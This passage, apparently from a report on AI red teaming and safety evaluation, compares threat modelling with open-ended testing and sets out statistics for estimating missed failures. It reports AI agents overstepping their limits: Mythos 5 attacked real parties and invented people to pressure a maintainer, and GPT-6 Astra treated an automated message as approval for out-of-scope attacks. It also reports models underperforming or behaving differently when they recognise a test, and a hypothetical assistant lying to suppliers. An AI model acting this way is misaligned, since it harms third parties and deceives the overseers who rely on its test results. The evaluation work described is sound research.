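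Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic hopes the move will make results more credible. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. The new version also works with Bloom, which examines one chosen behaviour in depth, while Petri covers many behaviours more lightly. Anthropic's announcement contained no new comparison of models.

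Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 scoring scales. A full run usually takes a few hours, and the model usage fees are significant.

People are still better than models at deciding what to explore. In October 2025, Anthropic wrote that models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch but good at producing variations on a person's idea. Models have improved since then, but in January 2026 Anthropic's researchers still spent most of their seed-writing time brainstorming, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Petri can therefore explore many variations on people's ideas, but it may miss risks very different from those in the seeds.

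Human testers also sound more like real users. Anthropic found that its AI auditors used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people do in ordinary chats with AI. Some judgements depend on knowing how a person would feel. Microsoft's red team has played users who are grieving or thinking about self-harm. It is working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for telling an acceptable response from a risky one.

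### Public competitions

A developer can also offer prizes and invite anyone to look for flaws. OpenAI did this on 5 August 2025, the day it released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reports that the target was the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, which runs on most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory. Participants had three weeks to find problems that nobody had reported.

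Under the rules in *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), each team could submit up to five findings. Teams could study the model's internals but not retrain it. The search was open-ended within nine topics that OpenAI suggested, including deception, sabotage, leaks of private data and hiding abilities during tests.

Judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, reach (the number of people it could affect), novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method. A flaw that exposed the sensitive personal data of a few thousand people might get 5 for severity and 2 for reach. It would get 0 for novelty if the flaw was already known. Three of the seven judges worked at OpenAI, and others came from Anthropic, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

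The contest attracted more than 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a German research centre whose team reached the top 20. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by a participant, ndurner, reports more than 600 submissions. Ten winners were due $50,000 each, and Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, announced that it was one of them. Fifteen teams presented their work at a workshop in October.

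The findings included weaknesses in safeguards that rely on a model's reasoning, leaks of documents supplied to the model, and deliberately poor performance when the model recognised a test. According to ndurner, one team's method also worked on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. That suggests a public contest on one model can reveal problems in others.

Competitions reach people a company would not think of hiring. Victoria Westerhoff, who directs AI safety and security red teaming at Microsoft, praised OpenAI's approach when she spoke to Infosecurity Magazine. In a separate panel discussion, she said that excitement about AI could bring new kinds of people into cybersecurity. The magazine's example is people with a background in neuroscience.

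Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals*, welcomes OpenAI's contest but asks how anyone can judge novelty when the company has not made clear which flaws it already knows about. She also asks which findings lead to changes. The contest put little emphasis on familiar harms, such as misinformation or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Attachment was especially hard to submit because the rules favoured flaws that a program could reproduce, and a program cannot easily reproduce a relationship that develops over months.

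Another weakness was that the exercise took place after OpenAI had released the model. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or force people to install a safer version. The findings could still help with the next model and serve as a warning to people using this one.

Contest tools can also favour some participants over others. In a contest at DEF CON, people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model, and a panel judged their reports. One winner wrote in an account published by CSET that a simple web page was the easiest way to take part, but that automated testing software was a huge advantage for those willing to use it. A pharmacist with a good idea but no programming skills might do better in an invited team.

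### Money, secrets and harm to testers

Ahmad and colleagues warn that human red teaming takes so much time and money that smaller organisations may be unable to do it on a large scale. A company can spread the cost by turning discoveries into automated tests and reusing them on later models. A competition can make recruiting cheaper, but someone still has to pay for the prizes and read hundreds of reports.

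A successful exercise can also produce dangerous information, such as a new way around a safeguard that criminals could use before the developer fixes it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend limiting access to findings and disclosing them carefully. OpenAI's contest kept submissions private until the deadline, but it also rewarded teams for sharing their tools, which helps defenders and may also help attackers.

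Early access can also be unfair. An outside tester may have a research project or business that benefits from seeing a model before competitors do. Testers can have this conflict of interest even if they are independent of the developer.

The work can also harm testers, who may spend their days imagining how an abuser thinks and reading violent or hateful responses. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm and lower productivity, and are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups. Ahmad and colleagues call for mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers must be able to step away when they need to.

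Automated tools can reduce the amount of disturbing material people have to read but can't eliminate it, because someone still has to judge how a response would affect a real person. A company can offer counselling and breaks to 20 invited experts, but it would struggle to do the same for thousands of entrants in a public contest.

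## Which risks does each method find, and how do they work together?

Suppose a developer is about to release an assistant for small businesses. It reads the owner's email, writes replies, and pays bills of up to $2,000 without asking. One team does threat modelling and another does open-ended red teaming, and they don't share their findings until both have finished.

The analysts start with harms they can name, mostly kinds of theft, while the testers start with the assistant and try whatever seems worth trying. One tester, a bookkeeper, gives it her usual tasks for three weeks. The table lists what each team would probably find.

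| Danger | Threat modelling | Open-ended red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| A thief hides an instruction in an email, and the assistant pays him | Finds it, because security specialists know this attack well | Probably finds it, because someone will try it early |
| A gang takes $150 from each of 20,000 firms, too little for most owners to notice | Finds it by multiplying one small theft | Misses it, because each tester sees one account |
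| An employee who is about to leave uses the assistant to pay herself | Finds it if the analysts count staff among the possible attackers | Finds it only if a tester thinks of playing her |
| The assistant pays a bill twice after the supplier sends a reminder | Finds it if an engineer goes through the payment process step by step | Probably finds it within days of ordinary use |
| The owner asks for more time on a late bill, and the assistant tells the supplier that the owner's father has died | Probably misses it, because there is no attacker and nothing breaks | Finds it if a tester reads the sent messages |
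| After a year of good service, owners stop checking their bank statements | Finds it only if someone thinks of it | Misses it, because the exercise lasts three weeks |

The teams also produce different evidence. The analysts estimate that the gang could steal $3 million, but nobody has seen this theft happen. The bookkeeper can show her colleagues the message about the dead father, so they know the problem is real, but she can't say how often it would happen.

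Threat modelling mainly requires specialists' time, and they can reuse much of the work for the next product. For red teaming, the developer must pay for more testing as the product changes. Ahmad and colleagues warn that an updated system may no longer have the risks testers found in an earlier version, or the earlier exercise may have underestimated them.

The message about the dead father illustrates the claim that open-ended red teaming finds risks that threat modelling misses. It is not evidence for that claim, because the example is invented.

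### Experiments on ordinary software

To test the claim fairly, researchers would give two groups, one using each method, the same AI model and number of hours, then count the serious dangers that only one group found. Campos and colleagues recommend using both methods but did not run such a test. Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's exercises but report no comparison group.

Software engineers have run controlled experiments on whether testers do better with a written plan. In exploratory testing, a tester learns about a program, thinks up tests and runs them at the same time. In scripted testing, the tester first writes down each test with its expected result and then works through the list. Exploratory testing closely resembles open-ended red teaming. Scripted testing is more like the targeted tests that follow from a threat model than like threat modelling itself.

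*Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes an experiment that their group published in 2007. 79 students in Helsinki looked for defects in two sets of a text editor's features, including about two dozen that the researchers had planted in each set. Each student spent 90 minutes testing one set with a script and 90 minutes exploring the other. On average, they found 6.37 defects with scripts and 7.04 without. If the methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9 times in 100, so the researchers could not conclude that exploration found more.

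However, the students had spent an average of seven hours preparing their scripts. With that time included, scripted testing found about 0.75 defects an hour and exploration about 4.7. Scripted testing also led to twice as many false reports, such as duplicates and defects that did not exist.

Itkonen and Mäntylä repeated the experiment with 51 students and no time limit on the testing. Again, the methods found similar numbers of defects, and exploration took less preparation. The order may have favoured exploration, because 48 of the 51 students did the scripted part first and so had already practised on the editor.

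Exploratory testing did much better than scripted testing when the scripted testers had to write their scripts during the session. In *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014), 24 professionals and 46 students each used one method for 90 minutes, including any time spent writing scripts. The explorers found an average of 8.3 defects each, and the scripted testers found 1.8.

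The explorers also reported 131 defects that the researchers rated severe or critical, compared with 16 from the scripted testers. They found 30 defects that appeared only after a combination of three or more inputs, compared with 2 for the scripted testers. Afzal and colleagues suggest that even professionals struggle to write scripts for anything beyond simple combinations.

Together, the experiments show more about the time each method needs than about the insight it gives. The methods did about equally well when testers could prepare their scripts beforehand, but exploration did much better when they could not. A developer three weeks from release is in much the same position as the testers with 90 minutes. Preparation is easier to justify for a developer who plans to run the same tests on ten versions, because seven hours of it works out at 42 minutes per version.

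The experiments also leave out much of what makes red teaming hard. The testers had a user's guide that explained how the editor should behave, so they could recognise a defect. A tester who finds an odd response from an AI assistant may have no such guide. The researchers also counted defects of every kind, whereas open-ended red teaming is meant to find the kinds that nobody has listed.

A stronger argument for using both methods comes from an earlier student experiment by Houdek and colleagues, summarised by Afzal and colleagues. It compared reviews, systematic testing and unplanned testing. No single technique revealed a majority of the defects, and only 44% of the defects were found by more than one technique.

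Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a research review which found that combining testers reveals more faults than combining techniques. The developer of the payments assistant might therefore find more faults by spending any leftover money on a second bookkeeper to test it than on another testing method.

### What testers have found in AI models

OpenAI has published several examples of risks that its red teamers found. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers found GPT-4o imitating users' voices, and that GPT-4 could convert text to and from formats such as Base64, which makes ordinary writing look like a jumble of letters and digits. OpenAI then studied whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a text so that another model could recover it.

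These examples don't show that threat modelling would have missed the risks, because OpenAI does not say what its analysts had listed beforehand. An analyst could easily have thought of criminals using a model to imitate someone's voice, but would have found it harder to predict that the assistant would copy a user's voice without being asked.

A better-documented surprise came from a capability test rather than red teaming. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated networks. It did 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs also acted against real people and organisations on the internet, 19 times in all.

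In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. This is called a supply-chain attack because it reaches a target through software the target relies on. The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

AISI's security team discovered the problem when it noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour, and staff then searched the transcripts for similar cases. They found the behaviour through general network monitoring and by checking what the agents had done, not through a threat model or a red team.

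Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) went wrong, but this figure is hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents used the accounts it had left behind.

### Could AISI have foreseen it?

AISI had considered some of the risk. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had judged the danger acceptable with earlier models. It admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved, and that it did not expect agents to use the access against real people.

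According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were out of bounds. They did not explicitly forbid the agents from tricking people or using the internet for anything else, because AISI had seen no clear need for such a rule. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. But agents sometimes broke the rules even when the instructions were correct.

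Earlier in July, the AI platform Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed a break-in by autonomous agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its own security tests (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). An up-to-date threat model might therefore have led AISI to restrict internet access, but analysts would have been much less likely to predict the invented people.

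They would have had even more trouble predicting the model's reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines the arguments Mythos 5 gave for treating the maintainer as fictional. One was that a designed exercise must contain a way in, and the model had found only this one. The investigation calls this argument circular because it assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although the year was in fact 2026.

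AISI's early analysis found mixed evidence on how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. If it did, the case exposes a gap in any threat model that considers only people or AI systems that intend real harm. An agent could harm someone because it has wrongly concluded that the person does not exist.

### From an incident to a measurement

By September 2026, AISI had built a test based on the July surprise. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes how AISI used Petri, an automated testing tool that Anthropic first developed. Another model, mainly Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the agent's environment, so the attacks could not reach real systems.

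The July incident influenced the design. When a task becomes too long for a model to take in at once, software replaces the earlier work with a summary, called a compaction message. These summaries had played a part in the July incident, and in September AISI used them to start simulations partway through a long task instead of running the whole task each time. It used 90 scenarios for the main measurement.

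GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside them.

This was a targeted test, because AISI already knew what behaviour it was looking for, but it still had an unexpected result. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. An automatic message then left the decision to the model, which sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the message probably did not come from a person. The two older models had never asked.

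The results of OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both sets of results can be right, because a model can behave better in everyday work and worse in one unusual situation. AISI might not have thought to test that situation without the July incident.

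The main weakness of AISI's measurement is that GPT-6 Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behavior. AISI concluded that information from earlier incidents is valuable for assessing models, but that a full assessment also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, which it called "an urgent and open technical question".

A later AISI test left more room for new behaviour. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting an attack route, gave the models a target and let them work out how to reach it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

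The models formed and tested hypotheses and built their own tools to attack the best-protected parts of the network. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. The exercise also revealed a misconfigured router in AISI's set-up that let the models reach protected systems more easily than intended. The network had no human defenders and the models had no safeguards, so the result does not show that they could break into any well-protected company. A typical run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

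In these cases, people found dangers by watching what models did when they had some freedom, whether or not anyone called the exercise open-ended. Zero Energy had a fixed target, and the July test was a routine measurement of hacking ability. A developer can therefore learn about unlisted risks from its targeted tests too, if someone examines what the model did as well as its score.

### How each method feeds the other

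The developer of the payments assistant would do better to have its threat modelling and red teaming teams talk to each other. It can use the threat model to set the red team's first priorities. The analysts rank hidden instructions in emails as the most serious danger, so security specialists get the most hours. The analysts also notice that the assistant writes to people who never agreed to use it, such as suppliers. They have no particular harm in mind, but ask the bookkeeper to spend a few days looking into these messages.

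OpenAI's organisers also use questions that don't specify a harm, which gives testers a lot to explore. For example, Ahmad and colleagues list a model's use of tools as a sample topic and ask where it might add to the risks, such as when a model makes purchases or financial transactions.

The bookkeeper finds the message about the dead father. The analysts now know that the assistant may lie to outsiders on the owner's behalf, so they write a scenario and work out how to measure it. The developer sets up 100 simulated late bills, and the assistant invents an excuse in 14 of them. If 50,000 firms each ask for more time twice a year, the developer can expect this many false messages a year:

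50,000 × 2 × 14% = 14,000

The bookkeeper could not have produced this number from one message, and the analysts would not have known to calculate it. If a fix reduces the rate to 1%, the expected number falls to 1,000. The developer can then decide whether that is low enough or whether the assistant should show such messages to the owner before sending them.

The analysts can also look for related dangers. If the assistant lies to a supplier, it might also lie to a tax office, where the consequences for the owner could be much worse. The analysts add this risk to the threat model and ask the testers to explore it. The testers may find that the assistant is honest with tax officials but reveals private details about the owner's staff, which starts the process again.

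AISI's response to the July incident followed a similar pattern. It began checking past evaluations for comparable behaviour it might have missed. It also planned tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that could stop an agent during a run, and checks that agents could solve each task in the intended way. It now works on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its instructions.

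Tests based on old findings can exaggerate how much newer models have improved. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, from earlier rounds of testing. One set consists of attacks that other AI models created to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so, as OpenAI points out, those earlier models naturally do worse on it.

A developer may also train its new model to resist the same attacks it uses in the test. A high score might then mean only that the model has learned to recognise those attacks. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each of these tests from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data.

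Tests can also become too easy. OpenAI stopped using two of its tests for prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an assistant reads) because recent models scored close to the maximum. A developer that only repeats its old tests will eventually learn very little from them, so it needs new findings from people or AI systems that are free to try something else.

### Does a threat model narrow the search?

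Open-ended testing may lose some of its benefit if testers read the threat model first, because people tend to look for the dangers they have seen listed. If they find those dangers, the organisers may take this as proof that the list was good. *Organization Matters* gives this worry some support, warning on the basis of interviews that a list of risk categories can turn into a script.

The list can also affect who takes part. If it is mostly about thieves, the developer may not think to invite a bookkeeper, and the assistant's lies to suppliers may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

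People with little preparation can find serious problems. Itkonen and Mäntylä describe a company that had two days to test a new web publishing system with very little documentation. Its 14 testers, mainly ordinary users with two days of training, reported about 150 defects. Their reports kept the company from releasing the system too early, and fixing the 65 most critical defects took three months. No second group tested the system with a detailed plan, so nobody knows whether a plan would have helped or hindered the testers.

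Defenders of preparation can reply that testers always have some idea of what to look for. Without a threat model, they fall back on their own habits and interests, and five security specialists may all try the same attack. Exploratory testing has this weakness in ordinary software too. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a study of three companies in which people had trouble tracking what testers had covered and found that results depended heavily on who did the testing.

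The experiments also suggest that explorers can make discoveries even when they are given guidance. Afzal and colleagues gave their explorers a list of functions to test and told them to think like users, and the explorers still found far more than the scripted testers. But the list only showed them where to look. A threat model that describes a particular thief and trick gives much stronger hints about what to find.

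Testers who work from a list of risks can still find unexpected ones, as Microsoft's second round of testing on Bing Chat showed. However, Microsoft did not have another team test the product without the list, so the list may have caused the testers to miss something.

A sensible compromise is to keep the threat model from some testers at first, because they can't forget it once they have read it. The developer of the payments assistant could tell the bookkeeper and a few others only what the product does and let them work for a week. They could then read the threat model and spend the remaining time on the dangers it seems to have missed.

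This approach wastes some time, since the uninformed testers will rediscover dangers that the analysts already know about. A small developer may not have that time to spare, but it could at least ask every tester to spend an hour with the product before reading anything, and to write down whatever seemed strange.

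## What does it show when a red team finds nothing new?

The developer of the payments assistant fixes every problem found in the first round of red teaming, then asks the testers to hold another 1,000 conversations. They report nothing new. They could easily have missed a rare problem, so the developer can't conclude that there is nothing left to find.

### The chance of missing a rare problem

Imagine that the assistant sends a customer's bank details to the wrong firm in 1 conversation out of 10,000. Any single conversation then has a 99.99% chance of going well. The chance that all 1,000 go well is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 90.5%. In general, if a behaviour has a rate of p and the testers make n independent tries, their chance of seeing it at least once is:

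1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here that comes to about 9.5%, so the testers would probably miss the problem, although a million customer conversations would produce about 100 cases of it. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case, they would need roughly 30,000 conversations. (The same formula explains why an attacker with many tries succeeds more often than one with a single try.)

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance that tests of different sizes will find nothing. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful requests, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 questions.

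| True failure rate | 520 tries | 2,100 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Testers can also use the formula to estimate how common an unseen problem could be. They set (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solve for p, the rate at which n tries would miss the problem only 1 time in 20. For samples of more than about 30, the answer is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who read about operations with no complications, or who have not yet had a disaster of their own.

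After 1,000 conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. At that rate, 10 million customer conversations would include 30,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

Kaur nevertheless rejects the view that clean results are close to worthless. An assistant that fails 1 time in 100 would get through 520 tests without a failure about 0.5% of the time, while one that fails 1 time in 200 would do so about 7.4% of the time. A clean result is therefore 14 times as likely from the better assistant. If the failure rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the chances are 59% and 77%, so a clean result hardly helps to tell the two apart.

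A modest test can therefore provide good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. Kaur does not claim to know whether the most catastrophic harms are common or rare, because researchers dispute their rates and mostly have not measured them.

### What counts as a try

The formula requires independent tries, but red teamers rarely work that way. If an expert sends 100 messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts the whole session as one try. A second try requires someone else to start again without knowing what the first expert found.

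If 20 experts work separately and none of them finds a particular problem, the upper limit on the chance that another expert like them would find it is about 14%. The chance that a customer will run into the problem could be very different.

Prepared tests can overlap too, because they often include many versions of the same request. Under Kaur's correction, 1,000 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, count as fewer than 300 independent prompts.

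A single attempt by an expert can still provide a lot of evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert gets a harmful response from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Finding nothing is therefore nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

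To rely on a red team's failure to find a dangerous ability, the developer has to know how often its experts succeed when the ability is there. Kaur recommends measuring this on a model known to have the ability. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. The check is less useful for open-ended red teaming because the developer can only plant problems it has already thought of, and testers who find all of them may still miss a more unusual one.

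### Testers who differ from customers

The upper limit from the rule of three holds for customers only if they use the assistant in the same ways as the testers, and in the same proportions. Suppose the assistant misreads the amount on every invoice written in Portuguese. The testers use only English invoices, while 5% of customers' invoices are in Portuguese. After 1,000 clean tests, the testers calculate an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, but the true rate for customers is 5%. Another 100,000 clean tests in English would lower the limit and make it even more misleading.

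Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real conversations with chatbots. On a measure of similarity in wording, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real questions. Most of the real questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write.

Red teamers deliberately look for problems, so in the areas they explore, they will probably run into them more often than customers do. Finding nothing new there may therefore be more reassuring than the rule of three suggests, but it provides no evidence about areas they never tried.

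The length of the exercise also matters. When a trial has found no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

Even when no prompt causes a failure, some come closer than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these differences to predict what would happen with many more prompts. For each prompt, they measured the probability that a model's response would show a chosen behaviour. If the probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is:

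1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

A few risky prompts can greatly increase the overall chance of failure. If 1,000 prompts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 9.5%, as before. If ten of them have a 1 in 100 chance instead, it almost doubles to 18%.

Jones and colleagues therefore based each forecast on the ten highest probabilities in the test. They converted these to a scale on which the top score rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. They could then draw a straight line through the ten points and extend it to a much larger number of prompts.

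They tried the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Their method underestimated the risk of the riskiest prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The forecasts depend on testers and users sending the same kinds of prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the prompts differ. They also point out that real attackers may change their approach in response to the model. Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a popular model may handle billions of requests a day.

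Someone also has to choose the behaviour beforehand. The payments developer could use this method to forecast how often its assistant will send bank details to the wrong firm, but not to forecast a danger that nobody has named.

### Estimating how many problems remain

Biologists have a similar difficulty when they count animals they can't all catch. In capture-recapture, they catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group to see how many have marks.

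A developer can do the same with two red teams. Suppose the first team finds 20 problems and the second finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team has found a quarter of the first team's problems. If it has also found a quarter of all the problems, its 15 must be a quarter of 60:

20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 different problems (20 + 15 − 5), so about 30 remain.

The calculation requires the teams to work independently and the set of problems to stay the same, so the developer can't update the assistant between the two searches. Every problem must also be equally easy to find. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues consider this last condition the most troublesome when people check software documents (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, 2001).

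Similar teams make the estimate too low. If both consist of security specialists, they may find 10 of the same problems instead of 5. The estimate then falls to 30 problems. The teams have already found 25, so the developer would expect 5 more when there could be 35. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* repeats a criticism that in-house red teams are not diverse enough to achieve good coverage, so two teams from the same company may be a poor choice. Teams with very different skills may find too few of the same problems, which would make the estimate too high.

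Differences in how hard problems are to find also lower the estimate, even if the teams are independent. For example, there might be 20 obvious problems that each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 obscure ones that each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team would find 22 problems, and both teams would find about 16 of the same ones. The formula would then give a total of about 30 instead of 100.

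Researchers have used capture-recapture since 1992 in software inspection, where several people check the same document for mistakes, according to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, reports that the method's conditions do not fully hold in software development, so it underestimates how many faults remain. Briand and colleagues also found that the method tends to underestimate, and that its results are rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The payments developer would therefore do better to compare separate lists from at least four testers.

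The Good-Turing estimate needs only one pool of results. If many problems have turned up just once, others probably have not turned up at all. Suppose the testers submit 200 reports, and 12 problems appear in only one report each. The chance that the next report will describe a new problem is about 12 ÷ 200, or 6%.

The statistician Anne Chao developed a related formula that estimates how many problems are still missing. It squares the number of problems seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice. If 6 problems appear in exactly two reports, the formula gives 12² ÷ (2 × 6) = 12 missing problems, for a total of 52. This estimate also tends to be too low.

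*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies both formulas to a fuzzer, a program that feeds other software huge numbers of random inputs to make it fail. The fuzzer tested software that reads images, and Böhme counted the paths that the inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred only once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and the fuzzer had found an estimated 78% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours, the estimate was 98%. After a week, it had risen only to 99.7%, and the fuzzer had caused no crashes.

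*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when a fuzzer has found no errors, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper limit on the chance that its next input will expose one. But this applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses Chao's formula to estimate what a search through language-model prompts has not yet found, and similarly warns that the result depends on how the search generates its prompts.

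Red teaming also breaks the assumption that every try is a fresh draw from the same source, because testers learn from what they find. A fuzzer adapts to its findings to some extent too, but Böhme's estimates were usually still accurate. However, one forecast made ten minutes into a run was badly wrong. The formula predicted that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the program's statements five minutes later, but the fuzzer had reached 83.3%. A red teamer who discovers a new way past a safeguard could cause a similar jump.

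It can also be hard to tell when two reports describe the same problem. A fuzzer can identify paths automatically, but someone has to decide whether lying to a supplier and lying to a landlord are one problem or two. If staff use broader categories that leave only 3 problems appearing once, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 6% to 1.5%, although the testers have found nothing more.

### Models that recognise a test

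A clean result is also misleading if the assistant behaves better in tests than with customers. Entrants in OpenAI's 2025 contest saw a model change its behaviour when it recognised a test, and in 2026 AISI could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose the payments assistant lies in 1% of real conversations, but recognises 90% of tests and never lies in those. Testers will then see it lie in only 0.1% of tests on average. In 1,000 tests, they have a 37% chance of seeing no lies at all, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if the assistant behaved in tests as it does in real conversations. If it recognised every test, testers would never see it lie, however many tests they ran.

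Kaur argues that extra tests may add little when a model follows the same strategy in all of them, because the results are not independent. Trying the red team on a model with a known danger doesn't solve this, because the team may succeed 90% of the time with a model that hides nothing and still fail with one that does. The argument is theoretical, and Kaur does not measure how often this happens.

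The payments developer could compare obviously artificial tests with ones based on real customer conversations. If the assistant lies more often in the realistic tests, the earlier tests that found nothing deserve less trust. Jones and colleagues also suggest using their forecasts to monitor a model after release, when the developer no longer has to guess what users will ask.

### Deciding when to stop

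Böhme writes that deciding when to end a fuzzing run is mostly a judgement call. The same seems to be true of red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues list the main steps of a red-teaming campaign, from choosing the testers to building evaluations, but they don't include deciding when the testers have done enough.

Böhme found that the time since the last discovery is an unreliable guide to when to stop testing, because it can change enormously from one moment to the next. After 24 hours, a fuzzer had found nearly all the paths it could reach, but it had found the latest one only 31 seconds earlier.

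Another option is to ask the testers what share of the problems they think they found. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which software inspectors estimated this for defects, and the median error was zero. However, other people can't easily check such a judgement. A company can instead require inspectors to find a minimum number of defects, but Briand and colleagues warn that they may then find just enough to pass.

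Kaur bases the release decision on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Before testing, it considers it equally likely that the model's failure rate is 1 in 100 or half that. It would then need 915 attempts without a failure to approve the release. If the two possible rates were 1 in 10,000 and half that, it would need 92,097. For even rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers say openly that clean tests cannot settle whether the model is safe enough to release, and rely on other kinds of evidence.

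The payments developer could set its own stopping rule before testing starts. For example, it could test until the chance that the next report describes a new problem falls below 2%, and restart the count after any major change to the assistant. It should also consider how serious the latest findings are, because a rude email and an emptied bank account count equally in the Good-Turing estimate.

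Before stopping, the developer could bring in one more tester with a different background, perhaps a debt collector. If she quickly finds something new, the first testers had probably run out of ideas while the assistant still had undiscovered problems, and the search should continue.

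## What do company policies and laws require about unknown risks?

The payments developer chose to look for dangers missing from its list and could stop at any time. Developers of the most advanced models have published promises about how they manage risk, and some are also subject to laws. Most of the promises concern risks already identified.

### Near-zero scores for company policies

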